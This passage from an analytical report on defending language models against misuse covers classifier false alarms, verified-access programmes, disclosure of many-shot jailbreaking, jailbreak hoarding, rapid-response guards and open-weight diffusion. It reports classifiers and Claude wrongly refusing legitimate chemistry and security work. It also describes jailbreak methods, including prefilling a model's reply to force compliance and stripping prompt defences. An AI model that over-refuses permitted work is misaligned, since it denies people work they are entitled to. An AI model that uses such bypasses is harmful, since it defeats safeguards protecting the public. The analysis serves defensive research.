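A company can also look for repeated flags from the same account, as Anthropic suggests in its summary of the demonstration. Suppose that 100 of every million accounts are hostile, that each account sends 100 prompts, and that each harmless prompt has an independent 0.05% chance of a false alarm. About 20 honest accounts per million would collect three or more flags. If nearly all the hostile accounts also collected three or more, attackers would hold more than four-fifths of the accounts with that many flags.

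That calculation doesn't hold for specialists, because their false alarms are not independent. Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but 26% of those in GPQA. A chemist who asked a dozen questions as hard as GPQA's would expect about three false flags. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so better models should help. Still, an average refusal rate of 0.05% is a poor guide to how often the classifiers wrongly refuse people whose work most resembles an attack.

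Security researchers have run into the same problem with Claude. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Claude rejected even simple follow-up messages if something earlier in the conversation had triggered its cyber safeguards, so researchers had to restart the session. Judging a message in context makes attacks harder to disguise, but one false alarm can then block a long stretch of legitimate work.

### Verifying who is asking

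If attackers and honest users send the same text, a company needs information from outside the prompt to tell them apart, and some companies now check who the user is. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (April 2026) described OpenAI as moving from restricting what its models do towards verifying who can use their most sensitive capabilities. OpenAI planned to extend its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. OpenAI says its classifiers refuse fewer requests from approved defenders, but its usage policies still apply to them.

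Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program distinguishes between activities as well as people. Anthropic blocks work with almost no legitimate use, such as developing ransomware, and users can't apply for an exemption through the programme. It also blocks dual-use work, such as exploiting software flaws, but defenders can apply for an exemption. A later version of the programme has three tiers, including Defense Access, which includes malware analysis and incident response, and Red Team Access, which includes authorised penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission).

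The base-rate arithmetic supports treating verified users differently. Suppose only one prompt per million from this group is hostile, instead of 100. With 95% detection and a 0.05% false-alarm rate, only about one flag in 500 would catch a hostile prompt. Relaxing the classifier for this group would let through very few extra attacks and keep a lot of honest work from being flagged. But an attacker who got into the group would have a more helpful model and weaker safeguards, so each success could do more harm.

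Verification also makes losing an account a stronger penalty. An attacker can replace an ordinary account for about $20, as we assumed earlier, but a second verified identity is much harder to get.

Access checks also burden honest users. Anthropic aims to respond to applications within seven business days, which is a long time for someone dealing with an attack in progress. OpenAI's checks for individuals cover identity and hardware security keys. Anthropic's application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excludes organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement that limits what Anthropic stores, so some organisations with the strictest confidentiality requirements may find it hardest to get access. Independent researchers can apply to both companies, but applying is difficult for those who need to stay anonymous.

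Verifying a user's identity does not establish their intent. A verified penetration tester could attack a system without permission, and a thief could take over a verified account, which is one reason to require hardware keys. Verification also does not authenticate text from outsiders. A malware analyst has to open hostile files, and some may contain instructions aimed at the model. If the analyst's account has weaker safeguards, those instructions could do more damage there than in an ordinary account.

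These programmes cover cyber security, so they wouldn't help the content moderator. If the moderator needs only labels, the deployer can simply restrict the model's replies to a fixed list. An attacker who sent the same fifty abusive messages would then get back only a label such as "threat", and nobody would have to establish the sender's purpose. A safety tester who needs the model to write new attacks can't work within that restriction, so the company has to decide whether it trusts the person asking.

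## How attacks, defences and capable models spread

A company can check who uses its service, but it has less control over what people learn about attacking it or which other models they can run. Attacks, defences and models that learn well from context all spread from their first holders to others, a process called diffusion, but they do so at different speeds.

People can copy a jailbreak written in plain text as soon as they read it. A defence takes more work, because each provider has to adapt it to its own model, check for over-refusal and install it. Once the provider of a hosted model has done this, the defence covers every conversation on the service. Capable models spread more slowly because someone has to train them first, but nobody can recall the copies once the weights are public.

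### When publishing an attack helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when publishing research that people could misuse helps attackers more than defenders. They wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use the model to produce large amounts of fake text. OpenAI and its critics both borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually warn the software's maker, wait for a fix and then publish.

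This practice works well for software. The maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users receive it automatically. Flaws are harder to fix in other fields. In 2003, a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete fix was to stop using master keys, which meant changing the locks in each building.

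Publishing a result helps attackers more if they would not have found it themselves or heard of it from each other, and if they can understand it and use it without much further work. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the result but not to discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The benefit to defenders depends on whether they already knew of the problem, how many more people will start working on it, whether an effective fix exists, and how hard that fix is to deploy everywhere.

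Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common argument that researchers may as well publish because another group will soon publish the same thing. Every group could say this, so the two advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, mainly because AI misuse often exploits social habits that society can't easily change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. This reason applies less to jailbreaks, which exploit a weakness in a product that its developer can change. In that respect a jailbreak is more like a software flaw, although the fixes are usually less complete.

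### The disclosure of many-shot jailbreaking

Anthropic published many-shot jailbreaking in April 2024, after briefing other developers in confidence and adding some defences to its own systems. It gave four reasons for publishing. Wider awareness would speed up work on a fix, and the company wanted developers to get used to sharing such findings. The attack was simple enough that others would probably find it soon, if they hadn't already. The models of the time did not yet pose catastrophic risks, so it was better to deal with the problem before more dangerous models arrived.

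Attackers could probably have found the method without help. Zeming Wei and colleagues had published a version with a few demonstrations in 2023, and the remaining step was to add more as context windows grew. Under Shevlane and Dafoe's rule, Anthropic's third reason counts only to the extent that attackers would have found the method themselves, not because other researchers would have published it. Shevlane and Dafoe would also disregard the fact that earlier papers had revealed most of the idea. That seems too strict here, because a rule adopted in 2024 could not have withdrawn a paper published in 2023.

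Using the method took little skill. A reader could understand it from one sentence and needed no code, although the basic attack required API access and a supply of demonstrations. People who would never have thought of the attack could therefore easily carry it out. Attackers could also learn from the study which defences had failed and that combining the attack with other jailbreaks made it work with shorter prompts.

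Among defenders, the largest developers learned little from the public paper because Anthropic had already briefed competitors. Publication mattered more for smaller developers, deployers and academics who had not heard about the attack privately. Several of them took up the problem. Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning and Chen and colleagues' SafeEnd both respond to many-shot attacks, though we can't know how much of this work would have happened without the paper.

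It is harder to say whether a fix existed in 2024. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a weakness is part of a system's foundations or could be removed by a fairly superficial change. Many-shot jailbreaking looked like a bit of both. It exploited in-context learning, which developers couldn't give up, and Anthropic's attempts to train the weakness away had only delayed the attack. But the warnings Anthropic placed around the prompt had almost stopped it on Claude 2.0. A hosted service could add such warnings for all its users, while people who had already downloaded an open-weight model would have had to add them themselves.

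On balance, the disclosure probably helped defenders of hosted models. Attackers gained a simple method somewhat earlier, while defenders gained several years of outside research and a partial fix they could deploy at once. The case is weaker for open-weight models. Anthropic's fourth reason also gets weaker over time, because a method published when models were fairly harmless stays public after models become more dangerous.

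### Jailbreaks that attackers keep to themselves

*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a 2026 essay, argues that attackers may be saving their strongest methods for more capable models. Using a jailbreak exposes it to discovery, and breaking a later model would be more valuable to the attacker. If so, the attacks that developers see today are weaker than the ones they will face, and current safeguards look more effective than they are.

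The essay makes the argument precise with a small model. A jailbreak has a half-life of h months, so the chance that it still works halves every h months. The value of using it grows by one unit each time AI capabilities double, which takes τ months. We can write the expected value of waiting Δ months as

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The first factor falls as the attacker waits, and the second rises. The value is highest when the attacker waits for Δ = h/ln 2 − τ, or doesn't wait at all if that number is negative. The essay sets τ to 4.3 months, the evaluation organisation METR's measurement of how long the length of tasks that AI systems can complete has recently taken to double. With that τ, waiting benefits the attacker only if the half-life h is longer than about three months.

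We calculated the figures below with the formula. The last column comes from asking whether the attacker could use the jailbreak both now and later, a question the essay's model leaves out.

| Half-life | Best delay | Chance it still works by then | Value compared with using it now | Holding back is best only if one use would ruin the jailbreak with a probability above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | – | – | – |
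| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 times | 82% |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 times | 53% |
| 5 years | 6.9 years | 39% | 7.8 times | 13% |

If a jailbreak has a half-life of six months, an attacker gains only about a fifth by waiting to use it. Waiting is worthwhile only if a single use would almost certainly give the method away, which is unlikely for one quiet conversation among millions. The case for hoarding is strong only when jailbreaks last for years. The essay mentions an estimate that undisclosed software flaws survive for a median of about five years, but a jailbreak has to keep working while the developer replaces the model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as separate OpenAI releases between December 2025 and April 2026. A jailbreak with a half-life of a year would have to survive many such changes. Some do carry over,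 and the essay notes that new models are sometimes vulnerable to very common jailbreaks.

The result also depends on how value grows with capability. If value doubled with each doubling of capability, instead of rising by one unit, an attacker whose jailbreak had a half-life above 4.3 months would gain by waiting forever, and one with a shorter half-life would never wait. Real attackers also have reasons to act early: they need money, fear arrest and worry that a rival will use the same method first.

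Hoarding would make models look safer in incident reports and lists of public jailbreaks. It would have less effect on tests by paid experts, who have no reason to save their methods for later. The UK AI Security Institute's experts have found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. The essay's other point does not depend on hoarding and seems stronger to us. Many skilled people, such as professional hackers, have not bothered with jailbreaks because the models were too weak to help them. As models improve, these people may start trying, and measurements of present attackers would not include their skill.

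### Learning a defence from a few attacks

A developer that can't prevent every jailbreak can try to fix each one quickly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a defence could learn to block a whole class of attacks from one or a few examples. Such a defence would greatly help developers, who would otherwise need a new fix each time an attacker reworded a known method.

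The researchers used six types of jailbreak, including many-shot jailbreaking and attacks that escalate over several turns, against three models (GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B). A guard model checked each prompt first. After the defence had seen some successful attacks of each type, they tested it on new attacks of the same type and on altered versions that it hadn't seen. For many-shot jailbreaking, for example, the altered version contained more demonstrations.

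All the defences relied on proliferation, in which a language model read an observed jailbreak and wrote variations on it for other harmful requests, up to 1,000 for each type of attack. Proliferation itself uses in-context learning, because the defender gives the model the attack as an example.

The researchers then compared five ways of using these variations. Fine-tuning the guard on them along with harmless prompts worked best. With one observed example of each attack type, this method cut the success rate by 99.6% for similar attacks and 93.6% for altered ones. It only slightly increased refusals of ordinary requests.

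Two of the other defences worked through the prompt. One gave the guard the five most similar known attacks as demonstrations, and the other added protective text to the end of the user's message. Before the researchers added any variations, the protective text did better than fine-tuning. But it hardly improved as they added them, while the fine-tuned guard's average failure rate fell from 12% to about 1.3%. Text in the prompt was thus the better defence when examples were scarce, but fine-tuning worked better once a model could generate plenty of them.

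Better models may also speed up the response. Replacing the weakest proliferation model with the strongest reduced successful attacks on the fine-tuned guard by about 40%, although results did not improve steadily across the models in between. But attackers can also use better models to vary a jailbreak that has stopped working.

For these figures, Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards from the model's output. They also fixed the altered attacks in advance, so nobody designed an attack against the updated guard. They warn that attackers who know the method may find ways around it. The models and the guard date from 2024, and developers have since replaced them. In practice, companies update their defences after learning of an attack, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5.

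### The time to copy and the time to fix

Copying a published jailbreak takes minutes, but to block it a company has to notice the attack, build a defence, test it on legitimate requests and deploy it. If 100 people a day tried a published jailbreak on one service, and all of them succeeded until the company responded, each day of delay would allow 100 more successful attempts.

| Time to notice | Time to build and deploy a fix | Successful attacks before the fix |
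|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 day | 300 |
| 2 days | 14 days | 1,600 |
| 14 days | 1 day | 1,500 |

If the attackers then switch to altered versions, and the fix cuts their success by the 93.6% that Peng and colleagues measured, about six attacks a day still succeed. At that rate, another 300 successful attacks would take 47 days. A fix that generalises therefore prevents many attacks even though it doesn't stop them all, but a company that takes two weeks to notice the problem loses much of the benefit of then fixing it within a day.

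Withheld jailbreaks are difficult for rapid response because the developer needs an example to learn from, and an attacker who uses a method rarely and in private may never provide one. Peng and colleagues recommend paying anyone who reports jailbreaks, which helps if most people who discover new methods are well-meaning and use methods similar to the attackers'.

If a single answer to a request could contribute to a catastrophe, even a fix the next day would come too late, so the developer needs defences that work the first time.

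If four services fix a shared weakness in three days and a fifth takes a month, attackers can move to the fifth. Hosted services do have one advantage over ordinary software, which is that the provider can change a classifier or hidden instruction for everyone at once, so attackers never get the code of the fix while users are still waiting for it. With ordinary software, attackers can exploit that wait. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases at about $1,000 each, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

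### Cheaper models for everyone, better models for the leaders

Attackers can avoid a well-defended service altogether if they can get an equally capable model elsewhere. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how this becomes easier over time. They write a model's performance as

p = f(i)

where i is the money invested in computing power for training and f describes how efficiently that money turns into performance. Better chips and better algorithms both improve f. In 2017, training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5.

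The improvement makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more people can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also lets a given budget buy more performance, which they call the performance effect. Suppose the cost of training a model to a given standard falls by a factor of ten every two years. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million in four years, within reach of many more companies. But a company that still spent $1 billion could then train a model that would cost $100 billion today.

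Leading companies therefore tend to discover dangerous capabilities first and to stay ahead as those capabilities spread. They also increase their spending and keep some advances secret, which widens the gap. The gap narrows where performance has a ceiling, because leaders near it have little room to improve while others catch up.

A lead in model capability helps defence only if the defenders can act on it. In cyber security, a company with the best model can look for flaws and repair them before weaker models find them. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable model may not quickly find a cure for a biological agent that a weaker one helped to design. A model that can help with a particular crime can also still do so however far the leading models advance.

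Newer figures on falling costs measure the cost of running a model instead of training one. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the price of reaching a given test score has fallen 13-fold a year. The price falls 75-fold a year when a model has just reached a new level, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

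At the 13-fold rate, an automated attack that needs $1,000 of a model's work today would cost about $77 next year. A guard of constant quality would become cheaper at the same rate, so falling prices alone don't change the ratio of attack cost to defence cost. But they do put a given method within reach of more attackers, and they let a developer afford to check more of its traffic.

### How far behind the open models are

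For an attacker, the more important measure may be how long open-weight models take to match today's best hosted ones. The most recent estimate, about three months, comes from Raschka (2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro had reached a score that a closed model first achieved 93 days earlier. Another open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January.

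These figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models* compares 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the longer figure may be more accurate.

The lag also appears to be longer for cyber security than Raschka's general figure. In October 2026, Barry put it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3 (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The UK AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). About half a year is therefore a reasonable guess for how long a hosted model's safeguards can keep a new cyber capability from determined attackers. That is enough time to repair many software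 flaws, if defenders get access to the model and use it.

A short lag also gives attackers less reason to hoard jailbreaks. An attacker who waits will have a better open-weight model anyway, so a jailbreak is worth only the difference between the hosted model and the open one. In the essay's model, value rises by one unit every 4.3 months, so with a six-month lag that difference stays at about 1.4 units. Once open models are useful to the attacker at all, waiting adds nothing to the jailbreak's value, while the risk that it stops working keeps growing. This is our extension of the argument, and it fails if value grows faster than the essay assumes.

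### When the attacker runs the model

*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) distinguishes between who can use a system and who can modify it. Millions of people can use a hosted model, but only its developer can change the weights freely, although some services let customers fine-tune a copy under supervision. Anyone can use and modify an open-weight model.

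An attacker who runs the model can leave out most in-context defences, because software around the model adds them. These include system prompts, refusals placed after the user's message and filters for forged role markers. Ranking messages by source also offers little help, because the attacker writes both the system message and the user's. The attacker can also write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue from there.

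Peng and colleagues used this kind of control themselves. They needed a language model to write jailbreaks for their training data, and chose Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model that its developer had trained to refuse such requests. They supplied the start of its answer to make sure it complied. Their purpose was defensive, but attackers could also use this method.

Guard models, account limits and identity checks disappear for the same reason. So does rapid response, because the developer never sees the failed attempts and can't update the attacker's copy. A jailbreak that works on a downloaded copy therefore keeps working on it indefinitely. Only the protections trained into the weights remain, such as a low prior for compliance or a slow response to hostile examples, and these last only until someone retrains the model or edits its activations. Stealing a closed model's weights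 would have the same result.

Prompt-based defences still work on open-weight models when the attacker is only a customer. Suppose a bank runs an open-weight model as an assistant on its own computers. Its customers can't remove the system prompt or the refusal added to the end of each message, just as they couldn't on a closed service. The bank can also respond to new attacks without waiting for the model's developer. But it has to find out about those attacks, install the defences and maintain them itself, and every other such deployer has to repeat the same work.
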